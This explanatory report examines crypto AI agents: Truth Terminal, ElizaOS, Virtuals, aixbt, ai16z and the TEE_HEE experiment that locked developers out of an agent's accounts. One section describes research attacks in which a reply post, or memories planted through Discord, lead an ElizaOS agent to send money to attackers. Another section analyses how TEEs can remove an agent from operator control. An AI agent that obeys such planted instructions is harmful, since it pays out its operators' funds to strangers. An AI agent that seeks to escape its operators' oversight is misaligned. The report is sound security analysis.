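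One gift shows how little the reported value of these holdings meant. Fans searching the Backrooms logs found a passage in which one of the Claudes outlined a token that would give half its supply to a character called Tim. Someone promptly created the token, called it SCOOP, and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal. That share was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Because Truth Terminal's wallet held half of all SCOOP, trying to sell much of it would have crashed the price.

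By December 2024 the wallet had grown to about $37.5 million, according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a weak source that anonymously rewrites other reporting. If that figure is right, little of it came from GOAT, because the October holding would have been worth only about $2.5 million even at the token's highest price. Other gifts had become worth more, notably Fartcoin, a second token based on the bot's posts, whose market value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025.

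The bot could not spend any of this money. In late October Blockworks was still writing about the power to sign transactions as something the bot might get in the future. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its money, but Lazar explains that this couldn't work because the bot could act only through Ayrey. On 21 October Ayrey wrote, "The wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me". He promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar body, and to leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. Days earlier he had talked of letting the bot see its balance and act on it, but he also wrote that giving it the ability to transact was the least interesting part of the project.

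### The foundation and the claim to legal rights

The promised body was set up in January 2025 as a foundation to hold the wallets and the project's intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). The non-profit around the bot has been called Truth Collective. Ayrey presented the foundation as a short-term arrangement, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. The foundation had enough money to hire staff, award grants and buy processors.

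Its first known transaction was a private sale of some of the Fartcoin on 21 January. Ayrey and a finance committee had discussed how to manage the holdings without disturbing the market, and they accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that the sale was on condition that the buyer hold the tokens "responsibly". Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, a token that Ayrey had disclosed three months earlier he personally held in large amounts. The process was more formal than one man controlling the wallet key, but it was hardly the transparent one Ayrey had promised, and humans made every decision.

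Pirate Wires describes the foundation as a step towards legal personhood, because it lets the AI enter into contracts "with the help of human custodians". In practice, only the custodians can sign. Lazar notes that law and morality currently treat an agent as software operated by the person who deploys it. A foundation doesn't change that. It gives the money a legal owner that is neither Ayrey nor the bot, which protects the fund if Ayrey dies or changes his mind. Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, but the offer has no effect unless people carry it out.

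Ayrey's plans for the fund follow goals in the bot's output, which include planting forests and developing a line of adult novelties. If he and the custodians carry out those plans, the model's output will have directed real money. But they would still be operators with the power to interfere, even though they have promised not to.

### Is a curated bot a performance?

Sceptics argue that Truth Terminal's independence was a show directed by Ayrey. He chose the training text, wrote the prompts, selected the branches and held the key. Blockworks called the output "a somewhat human-guided stream of consciousness". Ettinger quotes a sceptic who went further, saying that the AI had planned nothing, that people had coached it into saying silly things, and that strangers had then turned those things into memes.

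Selecting which drafts to post can also mislead an audience, even when the model wrote every word. Suppose a model produces a moving plea for freedom in one draft out of twenty on average. Someone who reads twenty drafts has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and followers who see only the published post will think the model talks like that all the time. This could have happened without Ayrey intending it, because he was looking for novelty and so favoured unusual outputs.

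Competitors later used the same argument to sell their own agents. EigenCloud's *Sovra*, a 2026 announcement of an AI cartoonist, dismisses Truth Terminal as a puppet because its owner could change the prompts and held the access keys. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* calls ordinary agents a "puppet show" because a developer can control their memory, program, accounts and model. It describes an experiment that used a TEE to lock the developers out.

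Ayrey's defenders can reply that selecting a text doesn't make someone its author, just as an editor who picks poems for an anthology hasn't written them. Picking one draft out of eight supplies at most three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. By a standard estimate, English text carries roughly one bit per character, so the 135-character GOAT endorsement contains about 135 bits, far more than the selection supplied. Ayrey also didn't foresee the bot's personality, which came from a coding mistake. He told Agnew that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf, and Lazar calls him the agent's agent.

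The reply is right that the model composed the posts. Ayrey was involved but did not write them all. But the sceptics are right about control. Ayrey decided whether to let an endorsement of GOAT stand, and that yes-or-no decision was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the token's holders. His role was like that of a newspaper editor, who writes few of the words but decides what is printed. He also remained free to stop helping the bot, even if it did persuade him to start.

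Ayrey seems less sure of the bot's independence than many of its admirers. He told Agnew he was unsure whether the agent was in the model, in the ideas that people felt an urge to spread, or in the bot whose branches he selected. In Allen and colleagues' terms, Truth Terminal had some intelligence autonomy, because nobody dictated its sentences. It had no execution autonomy, and most of its dealings with money were not even automated, because a human had to approve each step.

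### The five questions answered

1. **Who chooses the words?** The model composes them, from training text that Ayrey chose. Ayrey selects among branches, has decided which messages it answers, and withholds some posts. There is no evidence that he rewrites them.

2. **Who can move the money?** Ayrey could in 2024. From January 2025 it was the foundation, with Ayrey and a finance committee making the decisions. In neither period is there any sign that the bot could sign a transaction.

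3. **Who can change the code or prompt?** Ayrey can, and he has. He added the filter on crypto posts, and his research lab, Upward Spiral, has since been training the bot towards what it calls "pro-social" values. Its conversations have become noticeably sweeter.

4. **Who can stop the process?** Ayrey can do it alone, by halting the program or by using his log-ins to silence the account. No report describes any technical barrier in his way.

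5. **Who can withdraw something it needs?** X can suspend the account, which would cost the bot its audience. Nobody can recall the underlying Llama model, because anyone can download it, but the bot still depends on whoever provides the computer it runs on.

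## ElizaOS and the launch platforms: what the software automates

Unlike Truth Terminal, which was one artist's experiment, ElizaOS is free software that anyone can use to run an agent. Shaw Walters and other developers launched it in July 2024. Each operator runs a separate copy, so the agents share code but have no common owner.

*Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) stresses that every part of the software is an ordinary program "under the full control of its user". This control was a selling point for developers, but people who bought the token connected with ElizaOS heard that an AI was in charge of the money.

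### The parts of an ElizaOS agent

A central program called the runtime passes information between the other parts. The operator describes the agent in a **character file**, which can contain a backstory, opinions, sample conversations, a writing style and the choice of language model. The file can be very short. An example in the elizaOS documentation has a name (Chef Mario), a one-sentence biography and a plugin that connects to OpenAI's models. The agent is the running program that uses this configuration.

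**Memory** is a database of past messages and facts. The runtime searches it for entries that resemble the current conversation and adds them to the text it sends to the model.

**Providers** add current information, such as the time, market prices or the balance of the agent's wallet. One of the three built-in providers calculates a "boredom" level for the agent from the latest messages.

**Actions** are the agent's tools, such as making an image, transferring tokens or placing a buy order. The code behind an action can block the model's request. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the code for swapping tokens first looks up a trust score and cancels the trade if the score is below a set minimum.

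**Evaluators** run after an exchange. They extract facts, track progress towards goals and write the results to memory.

**Plugins** package these parts so an operator can add them together. There are plugins for X, Discord and Telegram, for many blockchains and for the main model companies.

ElizaOS does not make the underlying model more intelligent. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that require reasoning and web browsing, three ElizaOS agents voting on each answer averaged 19 percent. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 29 percent and the best system scored 49 percent. They also describe three stages of development for crypto agents. At the first stage, an agent can manage a wallet, send tokens and use social media, and at the last it can plan and carry out a task without human intervention. In January 2025 they placed ElizaOS between the first stage and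 the second.

### From an incoming post to a reply or a payment

Suppose Magpie, the joke-telling agent, runs on ElizaOS and a follower writes to claim the 0.1 SOL prize. ElizaOS's *Message Processing Flow* describes what the program does next.

The program first checks that Magpie didn't write the message, since an agent that answered its own posts might never stop. It then saves the message to memory. If an operator has muted Magpie in that conversation, the program stops there unless the message mentions Magpie by name.

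Next a small language model decides whether the message deserves an answer. The program skips this step for direct messages, which always get one.

If Magpie is going to answer, the program combines the character file, recent messages, notes about the people involved and the list of actions into one prompt for a larger model. The model returns some reasoning, the actions it has chosen, any requests for further information and the text of a reply. If the reasoning or the actions are missing, the program tries again, up to three times. It discards the response if a newer message has arrived.

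When the only action is to reply, the program publishes the text. A payment takes more steps, which elizaOS's *Operations Flow* describes for Ethereum and similar blockchains. Words such as "send" or "pay" identify the request as a transfer. A model then extracts the amount, token, recipient and blockchain from the conversation, and ordinary code makes the payment.

Afterwards an evaluator may prompt the model to review the exchange, and the evaluator stores any new facts for later prompts. Magpie's later behaviour therefore depends partly on what strangers have told it.

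None of these steps needs a person's approval, although an operator can set the software to require it. In Allen and colleagues' terms, this is automation, with the model supplying some intelligence autonomy.

### What a person still does

An operator who has set up an ordinary ElizaOS agent can leave it alone for days. But several jobs remain with people:

- **Writing the character.** The operator decides what the agent is like and can rewrite the file later.
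- **Choosing and paying for the model.** The operator names the model in the character file and pays for its use. Changing the model can change the agent's behaviour even if the rest of the file stays the same.
- **Supplying the private key.** The Ethereum wallet plugin needs a private key in its settings, according to elizaOS. The software keeps the key away from the language model. In an ordinary installation, then, the operator can read the agent's private key and the model cannot.
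- **Providing a computer.** The operator can use a personal machine, rent a server from a company such as Amazon or pay for ElizaOS's own hosting service.
- **Keeping the social media account.** An operator can lose this account. X has suspended the accounts of both Walters and his company, Eliza Labs, as The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* reports.
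- **Fixing, changing and stopping the program.** The documentation from elizaOS lists commands to start, stop, update and permanently delete an agent. Others edit a single memory or erase them all.

ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), notes on a public audio discussion, acknowledges that the bot needs people "to fix the occasional issues" but says it otherwise works without human input.

### What changes inside a TEE

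The same software can run inside a TEE, which mainly changes who holds the agent's keys. elizaOS's *TEE Plugin* says the keys can be generated inside the TEE and never leave it, so the operator has no copy. The plugin also supports remote attestation.

The agent still depends on its model supplier and on the owner of the machine. The operator can change the agent only if the protected code allows it.

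elizaOS's *TEE Integration* calls the feature optional, says that "most agents don't need it" and recommends it to operators who have to prove their trustworthiness to users. So a buyer who knows only that an agent "runs on ElizaOS" can't tell whether its developer is locked out. Spore.fun was one ElizaOS project that did use TEEs.

### Planted memories

An operator is not the only person who can redirect an agent's money. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, showed that strangers could do it too, by changing what the model reads before it chooses an action. They write the agent's context at time *t* as

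*c*(t) = (*p*(t), *d*(t), *k*, *h*(t))

where *p* is what users ask, *d* is data from outside, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the stored history. The model assigns a probability to each possible series of actions given this context. An attacker needs to alter only one of the four parts, in a way that makes the attacker's preferred action the most probable.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to X and gave it a wallet on a test network, where the currency has no value. Somebody replied to the agent asking for 0.001 ETH, and it paid. The researchers repeated the request on the main Ethereum network and received real money.

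Marking outside text as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it could stop this attack, but the same defence failed against false memories. An attacker creates a false memory by planting an instruction in the agent's history through a conversation on Discord. Later, a different person on X asks the agent to send money to a friend. The agent's memory covers both platforms, so the program retrieves the planted instruction along with the genuine history, and the payment goes to the attacker.

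The researchers built a test with over 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attacks to find out how common the weakness was. Warnings in the prompt often failed when the stored history was corrupt. Fine-tuning the model to resist such attacks worked much better, and the model still did well on single-step tasks. An operator could also remove the agent's ability to send money, but many people want an agent because it can trade.

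According to its documentation, ElizaOS saves an incoming message before deciding whether to answer, so even a message the agent doesn't answer can end up in its memory.

A TEE would not prevent the attack, because the planted text arrives as an ordinary message and the protected program then signs the payment with its protected key. Locking the operator out could make things worse, since the operator could no longer erase a false memory.

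### Launching an agent on Virtuals Protocol

ElizaOS requires some technical skill, but Virtuals Protocol, a platform that opened its agent launches in October 2024, lets people create an agent and a token for it by filling in a form on a website. The form does not test whether the agent can do anything. According to Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?*, the creator enters a picture, name, ticker symbol and description, and can add social media links.

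The creator also commits VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency. Datawallet gives the price as 10 VIRTUAL, while Forkast gives a newer figure of 100. The platform then creates a billion tokens and sells them on a bonding curve, much as Pump.fun does, except that buyers pay in VIRTUAL. Every popular launch therefore also creates demand for the platform's currency. Once buyers have put in about 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token graduates to a pool on Uniswap, an automated exchange.

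Each trade on the curve carries a 1 percent fee, of which the creator receives 70 percent and the protocol 30 percent. If people trade $1 million of an agent's token, the creator earns $7,000, whether or not the agent is useful, and the protocol earns $3,000. The creator's 0.7 percent of each trade is more than twice the 0.3 percent that Pump.fun pays.

An agent can earn its own income. Users pay in VIRTUAL each time they use an agent's services, and Forkast reports that this money goes directly to the agent's wallet. These payments are better evidence that an agent is useful than trading fees are, because the payer gets a service.

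Virtuals offers developers an open-source toolkit called GAME, but the rating site Own Your Mind describes the engine that makes the decisions as proprietary software on hosted servers. If so, an agent that uses the engine depends on whoever runs those servers, and outsiders cannot fully inspect how it decides.

Virtuals has repeatedly changed how it sells tokens. In April 2025 it introduced Genesis, which the investment firm DWF Labs says allocated tokens based on people's activity on the platform, so that speed and wealth mattered less. LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders* describes four later launch options, all with a bonding curve and the same fee split. One lets founders cancel the launch and refund buyers after a 60-day trial, and another is for projects valued at $50 million or more. These changes affect who gets tokens and how founders raise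 money, but they don't make it harder for an operator to stop an agent.

LeoDex counts more than 44,000 agent projects launched on Virtuals since October 2024. Each launch creates a token regardless of what happens to the agent, so the number of working agents could be far smaller. In a review updated on 7 October 2026, Coin Bureau judged the platform's infrastructure for agent commerce credible but found lasting demand for the agents' services less well established than the token-launch business.

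### The theft from aixbt

Aixbt, a closely watched agent built on Virtuals, launched in late 2024 and posted commentary on crypto markets. Holders of its token could also use a terminal that analysed market data and sentiment.

On 18 March 2025 the agent AIXBT sent away 55 ETH, worth about $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the agent's overseer, known as 0rxbt, said somebody had gained access to its dashboard. 0rxbt also said the core systems were safe and the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The team paused the dashboard and moved to new keys.

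The Block also mentions "malicious prompting", which seems to contradict 0rxbt. Both accounts could be true if the dashboard let its users give the agent instructions. The intruder could then have commanded the agent directly from the operator's dashboard, without having to trick it with a public post as in the experiments by Patlan and colleagues.

The Block left open whether the incident was a hack or a scam. If 0rxbt's account is right, a person at the dashboard could get the agent to send money, and the team could replace its keys. An insider who staged the theft would also have had access to the money. The incident shows that people could move aixbt's funds while it was being called autonomous, but it gives little evidence of how often anyone intervened in the agent's daily posts.

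### ai16z, the fund "managed by an AI"

The boldest claim of autonomy involving ElizaOS came from its own developers. On 24 October 2024 Walters launched ai16z, an investment fund, on Daos.fun, a website where people raise money for a fund by selling tokens in it. The fund was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members use tokens to vote on decisions. An ElizaOS agent called "Marc AIndreessen", or AI Marc, was to manage it. The agent was modelled on Marc Andreessen, who had sent Truth Terminal its bitcoin, and the fund's name was a play on that of his firm, a16z.

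The plan gave people a large part in the agent's decisions. Holders of enough tokens could recommend investments to AI Marc, which would record how much money each person's advice would have made. Good tips would raise a person's trust score and bad ones would lower it. The size of a person's token holding would also affect their influence.

Andreessen noticed within days and posted "GAUNTLET THROWN" with a picture of the agent's profile. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reports that the total value of the fund's tokens rose to $96.6 million, although the fund itself held only about $1 million. Most of the fund's holdings were in Degen Spartan AI, another token that Walters had created. At the peak, buyers were paying nearly $100 for each dollar of assets, so they were not buying the tokens for what the fund owned.

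Promotional material often described the agents' autonomy in the present tense. Nelson (2024) reported in November that ai16z billed itself as a venture fund completely managed by an AI agent. An ai16z token document says two agents "handle the ai16z DAO fund through autonomous trading". The fund's website, elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, calls it the first DAO led by AI agents and says they use its assets to "execute precise trade strategies".

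### Who made the trades

When ai16z launched, AI Marc could not trade. In the discussion on 25 October, the day after the launch, the developers were still adding token swaps, and they promised that AI Marc would trade autonomously "in the near future". Two days later, elizaOS's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024) recorded that the agents were running on test servers and developers' own machines. Live trading was to be the last of three phases, after tests of the technology and practice trades with imaginary money. TEEs and freedom from the developers' control were also still only planned.

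Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported on 30 October that people were doing the trading on Daos.fun and that a human controlled the fund's private keys. The article wrongly gives the peak value of the fund's tokens, about $96 million, as the peak value of its assets, and it offers little evidence about the keys. Its main point, however, matches what the developers were saying in their own meetings.

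The fund later began selling some of its holdings by fixed rules. elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson* describes two, which depend on a token's trading volume. If a token had less than $500,000 of trading a day, the fund would sell at most $500 of it every five hours. A $100,000 holding would take about six weeks to sell at that rate. If a token had more trading, the fund would respond to each purchase by selling 20 to 40 percent of the amount purchased. The fund spent 70 percent of the profits on its own token and had bought over 200,000 tokens.

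A short conventional script or a patient person could follow both rules without a language model. According to the same page, the marketplace of trust, where the AI was supposed to use its judgment, would at first run only on simulated trades.

The project's website claimed that the agents were trading, but an FAQ added when the project changed its name in January 2025 says the team was "continuing to work on" the autonomous investor. The website also advertised $25 million in assets, which doesn't prove that the agents traded well. The project encouraged developers who launched tokens with ElizaOS to give the fund 10 percent of the supply, so its assets could grow without any investment decision, much as Truth Terminal's wallet had. Patlan and colleagues nevertheless wrote that bots built with ElizaOS managed over $25 million.

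People made the trades in the early weeks, and the later sales followed rules that people had written. None of the project's documents records a trade that the language model both chose and carried out with the fund's money. Walters had publicly described autonomous trading as a future step from the beginning, but a buyer who read only the website or the token document would have thought that the fund already traded autonomously.

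### The end of the ai16z token

The token reached about $2.47 on 2 January 2025, which valued the whole supply at more than $2.6 billion. By March it had lost 92 percent of its value. These figures come from a class action filed in April 2026, which ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarises. Andreessen's firm had meanwhile asked the project to change its name, and it had become ElizaOS.

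The plaintiff accused Walters and others of claiming that an independent AI managed a fund when insiders controlled it. The plaintiff also objected to how a new token replaced the old one in late 2025. The supply grew from 1.1 billion to 11 billion tokens, but existing holders allegedly received only 60 percent of the new supply. Someone who had owned 1 percent of the old tokens would have owned 0.6 percent of the new ones.

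No court ruled on these allegations. In August 2026 Walters announced a settlement that used up the project's remaining money. He called the claim "ridiculous" but said he could not afford to fight it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The foundation behind the token is closing, and Walters has told holders to expect no buybacks or other support. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the tokens' total value at about $305,000.

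Walters is still developing the open-source agent software and says he will never connect it to a token again. Operators can keep using ElizaOS because their agents never needed ai16z's token to run.

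## How secure hardware can lock a developer out

An operator who promises not to touch an agent cannot prove that they kept the promise, because nobody can prove that they have forgotten a password. To address this, Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, built TEE_HEE, an agent that began posting on X on 29 October 2024. They wanted outsiders to be able to check that only the program could post from its account or spend from its wallet.

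The main example given of the "mechanical turk problem" was Truth Terminal, whose posts passed through human hands. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Followers can't tell whether a developer is interfering with an agent, and a developer who has left it alone can't prove it.

TEE_HEE posted every thirty minutes and could send and receive ether, Ethereum's currency. Its makers called it a social experiment and said it had no connection with any token. Shaw Walters, whose ai16z fund had launched five days earlier, shared the idea the same evening.

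### The handover

The method begins with publishing the code, so that anyone can read what the agent will do with its passwords and keys. According to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, TEE_HEE went live at 3:16 pm California time, but its developers didn't release the code until 7:19 pm. For those four hours, outsiders had no published code to compare with the running agent. Phala makes dstack, the software that ran TEE_HEE inside its TEE, so it has an interest in the experiment's reputation.

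The program then generated the wallet's private key inside the TEE. Outsiders saw only the public address, and the code had no step that sent the key elsewhere. Locking the developer out of the wallet was the easy part, because no company can restore access to a blockchain wallet by resetting a password.

The X account was harder, because the developers had created it and knew its password. They gave the program the log-ins for the account and its attached email address. The program checked that the email account had no recovery option, then replaced both passwords with new ones generated inside the TEE. It also removed other means of access, such as a linked phone number, connected apps and devices that were still logged in.

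Immediately afterwards, the TEE issued a signed statement that included the account's name. The published code requests this statement only after the takeover, so if that code was running, the statement's existence showed that the takeover had happened.

Nous Research said the X account took so much work because it is hard to ensure that only an AI can access an account there. In its view, crypto seems like the natural money for machines only because a private key is easier to hand over than a password. It also found it ironic that an AI's digital autonomy should depend on physical hardware.

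### How outsiders check the statement

Remote attestation works by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing any part of a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. When a TEE loads a program *f*, it calculates the program's hash, *m*, known as the measurement. The program takes a public input *x*, and optionally a secret input *s*, and produces a response *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The TEE then signs a statement containing *m* and a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).

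Someone who receives the statement checks that the signature traces back to the company behind the TEE, that *m* matches the hash of the published program, and that *d* matches the input and response they were shown. Jin and colleagues tested the procedure by altering the program in ten trials, and the signed statement and the response in a hundred trials each. The checks caught every change.

In TEE_HEE's statement, *d* was the account's name. The statement also contained measurements of the software, a record of whether the machine's firmware was a version known to be secure, and a chain of signatures leading to Intel, which made the processor.

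Software loads in stages, so Intel's TEE also keeps running logs of what it has loaded. In the log that covers the agent's own program, the value starts at zero and each new entry *x*(i) updates it:

*m*(i) = H(*m*(i−1) ‖ *x*(i))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add an entry but cannot remove one, because the final value depends on every entry and their order. Phala published three entries for TEE_HEE: the hashes of its file system, a configuration file that names the agent's program, and a certificate. Applying the formula to these entries gave exactly the value in the signed statement.

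### What this proved, and for how long

The statement was good evidence that a genuine Intel TEE had loaded software with particular fingerprints, and that this software had run as far as naming the account. Someone who also read the code could infer that the new passwords and the wallet key existed only inside the TEE. Reading the code was necessary because a TEE would also run a program that emailed its password to the developer.

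The arrangement was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account's credentials in a log that the administrator could read, so that people could take the account back or pass it to another AI. Unlike a kill switch, this would return control without ending the agent. Nous Research mentions releasing only the account's credentials, so any ether in the wallet may have stayed out of human reach.

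The seven days ended on 5 November 2024. Neither the announcement nor the project's description of its code, which Ecosyste.ms (2024) copied two days later, records what happened to the account. The description lists "technically irreversible" transfer of control as a core requirement for true AI autonomy. TEE_HEE did not meet that requirement, because its makers had lent it the account for a week.

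The signature on a statement stays valid even if the facts change. Someone who checked TEE_HEE's statement a month later could still have confirmed the signature and the hashes, although the developers were supposed to have the password again by then. They would have had to read the code or the announcement to know that the guarantee had expired.

Promoters also overstated what the attestation could show. Thirty-four minutes after the announcement, somebody launched a memecoin called $TEE, whose total supply was soon worth $45 million at the market price. Phala told readers that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. The attestation could help show that the agent's program did not create or trade the token, but not what the developers did with their own wallets. There is no sign that the developers were involved.

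### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Allen and colleagues compare systems like these using three standard properties from computer security. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the system's secrets. Integrity means nobody has tampered with its calculations or messages. Availability means it keeps running and stays open to its users, even when somebody wants to block them.

A TEE aims to provide confidentiality, which protects TEE_HEE's password and wallet key, and integrity, which protects its program and memory. A blockchain offers integrity and availability but is public by default. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, because thousands of computers would have to stop at once to cause one. TEE_HEE ran on only one computer, and its makers wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it".

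A TEE can keep a developer from reading a key or altering a program, but it can't force anyone to keep supplying electricity or paying the bill. The bill can be small. In tests of Amazon's version, Jin and colleagues used a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, or about $32 a week, which was 18.5 times the price of the ordinary server they compared it with.

TEE_HEE's makers could not rewrite its instructions during its first week, but they could switch it off at will. So it was not sovereign in Hu and Rong's sense, and it had hardly any execution autonomy.

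An operator who can only cut an agent's power still has limited control over what it does, because they can read its public posts and end the run when the posts become embarrassing. Allen and colleagues describe a subtler method, called a rollback, in which the machine's owner restarts a TEE from an earlier saved state, erasing what the agent has learned since. The known defences require several machines to agree on which state is the latest, so a single machine cannot use them.

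TEEs usually encrypt stored data with a key tied to one chip, so if the chip fails, the agent's wallet key and money are lost. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a later version of the software behind TEE_HEE that moves key management to a group of machines. Each machine can hold a full copy of the master key, or the group can split it so that any *t* of the *n* machines can reconstruct it together. Spreading an agent over several machines makes it more available, but each machine that holds the key is another place from which it can leak.

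If five machines each hold a full copy of the key, the key survives even if four fail, but a thief needs to break into only one. If the machines instead hold shares, any three of which can rebuild the key, a thief has to break into three machines, but the key is lost if three fail. No choice of *t*, the number of shares needed to rebuild the key, gives the most protection against both theft and loss.

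### Is the published code what runs?

Phala claimed that anyone could confirm that TEE_HEE was following its public code "without interference from any third party—including its creators". The signed statement supports some of the premises of that claim much better than others.

The claim assumes that the program in the TEE is the one people have read. But people read source code, while a measurement identifies the finished software built from it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could build from different source code, or a corrupted build tool could add code without the developer knowing. The remedy is a reproducible build, which lets anyone produce an identical file from the same source and compare the hashes. Phala acknowledged that TEE_HEE's operating system was not yet fully reproducible. Outsiders could still download and examine the finished files, but a hidden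 change is much harder to find there than in source code.

Outsiders also could not fully check the configuration file, which the developers had to keep secret because it held passwords for outside services. The developers instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof showed that the secret file had the measured hash and named the right program. It did not cover the file's other lines, which could include settings and start-up options, so outsiders had to take those on trust.

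The record of the operating system is also puzzling. Phala says three of the logs cover the system's core, but two of them contain only zeros in the values it printed, so they recorded nothing. Another field may have recorded the missing information. Nous Research describes that field as a hash of the whole virtual machine, but Zhou and colleagues, writing about the later version, say it covers only the firmware.

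This was an early experiment, and none of these gaps is evidence of cheating. They can also be fixed, and the operating system that Zhou and colleagues describe has reproducible builds. But the announcement used the word "provably" freely, and in October 2024 an outsider could confirm less than that word suggests.

### Who can change the code later?

Attestation identifies the program running now but does not stop anyone from loading a different one later. The new program would have a different measurement, which people would notice only if they asked for a new attestation. The most important question is whether the new program can get the old one's secrets, because if it can, a developer who controls updates controls the agent.

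TEE_HEE's developers were probably locked out for its first week, as long as the published code really was running. According to Nous Research, the system had no remote log-in, and an administrator could influence it only by stopping it. The developers could have started a different program, but that program would not have had the password.

An agent meant to last for years can't easily work this way, because its developers could never fix a mistake. Zhou and colleagues let a smart contract control the updates. The contract keeps a list of approved program hashes, and the machines that hold the keys release an agent's secrets only to a program on the list. To add a new version, developers publish its hash and wait for enough designated people, such as security auditors or community representatives, to sign. The blockchain publicly records each approval.

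This replaces a developer's private power with power that is shared and visible. The claim is then that the developer cannot interfere *alone*, which is true only if they don't hold enough of the signatures to approve a change. Judging a claim that an agent's code is "governed on-chain" therefore requires knowing how many signatures a change needs and who can give them. The software that enforces the rule can also have faults. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, an outside review, found weaknesses in dstack's security and recommended a further audit of the key-holding service.

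### Do any passwords or recovery routes survive?

The X account's new password existed only inside the TEE, so nobody had a copy to keep. The code was written to release it on the seventh day, and anyone could read that it would. Any other leak would have to be hidden in the code or in the parts that outsiders couldn't check.

The developers did keep other credentials. The agent bought services from outside companies using keys that people had supplied, which were stored in the secret configuration file. Whoever had opened the accounts with those companies could presumably close them. This would not have let that person post as TEE_HEE, but it could have stopped the agent from generating posts.

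Account recovery also depends on X and the email company, which each control the passwords to their own accounts. The program had closed the recovery routes available to an ordinary user, but a TEE can't prevent X's staff from resetting a password, deleting a post or suspending the account. Defenders can fairly answer that the claim was about locking out the developers, who would have had to persuade X to help them.

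Nous Research suggested two ways to depend less on X. Platforms could run their log-in systems inside TEEs, so that outsiders could check those too. Or the agent could sign each post with its wallet key, and followers could ignore any post without a valid signature. Access to the account would then no longer matter much, because an intruder could not forge the signature.

### Does the hardware hold?

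TEEs protect a program mainly from other software on the same machine, including the operating system. Phala told readers in 2024 that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with the agent. Researchers have since published attacks that let someone with physical access to a server forge attestations, and Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope for their TEEs.

This matters more for a locked-out developer than for most users of TEEs. A hospital that rents a TEE from a cloud company wants protection from strangers, and guards keep them out of the building. But TEE_HEE's makers wrote that they could pull its plug, and Phala refers to "our server". So the people the TEE was supposed to exclude, or their close partners, had the easiest access to the machine.

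*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that attestation normally identifies the chip and the software but not who has custody of the machine. Intel has proposed that the company housing a server sign a statement that it controls that particular chip. If an agent ran in a large cloud company's data centre with such a statement, its developer could not easily get physical access to the machine. But people would then have to trust the cloud company. They have to trust the chip maker in any case because, as Allen and colleagues note, nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer from helping a spy agency produce valid attestations for a fake TEE.

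Nobody has reported an attack on TEE_HEE's hardware, but a joke account that lasted a week gave attackers little reason to try. An agent that controls millions of dollars would be a more attractive target.

### Where does the language model run?

The TEE contained TEE_HEE's loop, memory and accounts, but the language model ran elsewhere. The agent reached the model through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model suppliers. Nous Research said openly that it was trusting OpenRouter to handle the requests faithfully.

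Such a go-between can read and change everything that passes through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent cannot tell whether the answer it receives really came from the model. A person with the right access at OpenRouter or the model supplier could therefore have written TEE_HEE's posts, and the attestation would have looked the same. There is no evidence that this happened, but the experiment was meant to rule out a hidden human author, and it still depended on a company not to tamper with the text.

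Both known solutions use more TEEs. Xie and colleagues built a go-between whose sensitive part runs inside one. It has only 851 lines of code, so people can realistically check it, and it adds about six milliseconds to each request. This still requires trusting the model supplier. The other solution is to run an open-weight model inside a TEE on the graphics processors that AI uses. Nvidia made this generally available in June 2024, four months before TEE_HEE's launch. According to Allen and colleagues, it slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 percent and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Later developers therefore can't claim that the premise is technically infeasible.

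### Why attestation doesn't show good behaviour

Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". Suppose the operator of Magpie, the joke-telling agent, moves it into a TEE and publishes code that sends its whole balance to the first follower who mentions a bishop. The attestation would still be valid, because it confirms only that Magpie is running the published code.

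Even a careful reader of the code often can't predict what a language-model agent will do. The code mostly sends text to a model and acts on the answer, so the agent's behaviour also depends on the model and on what strangers write to the agent, as the false memories planted in ElizaOS agents showed.

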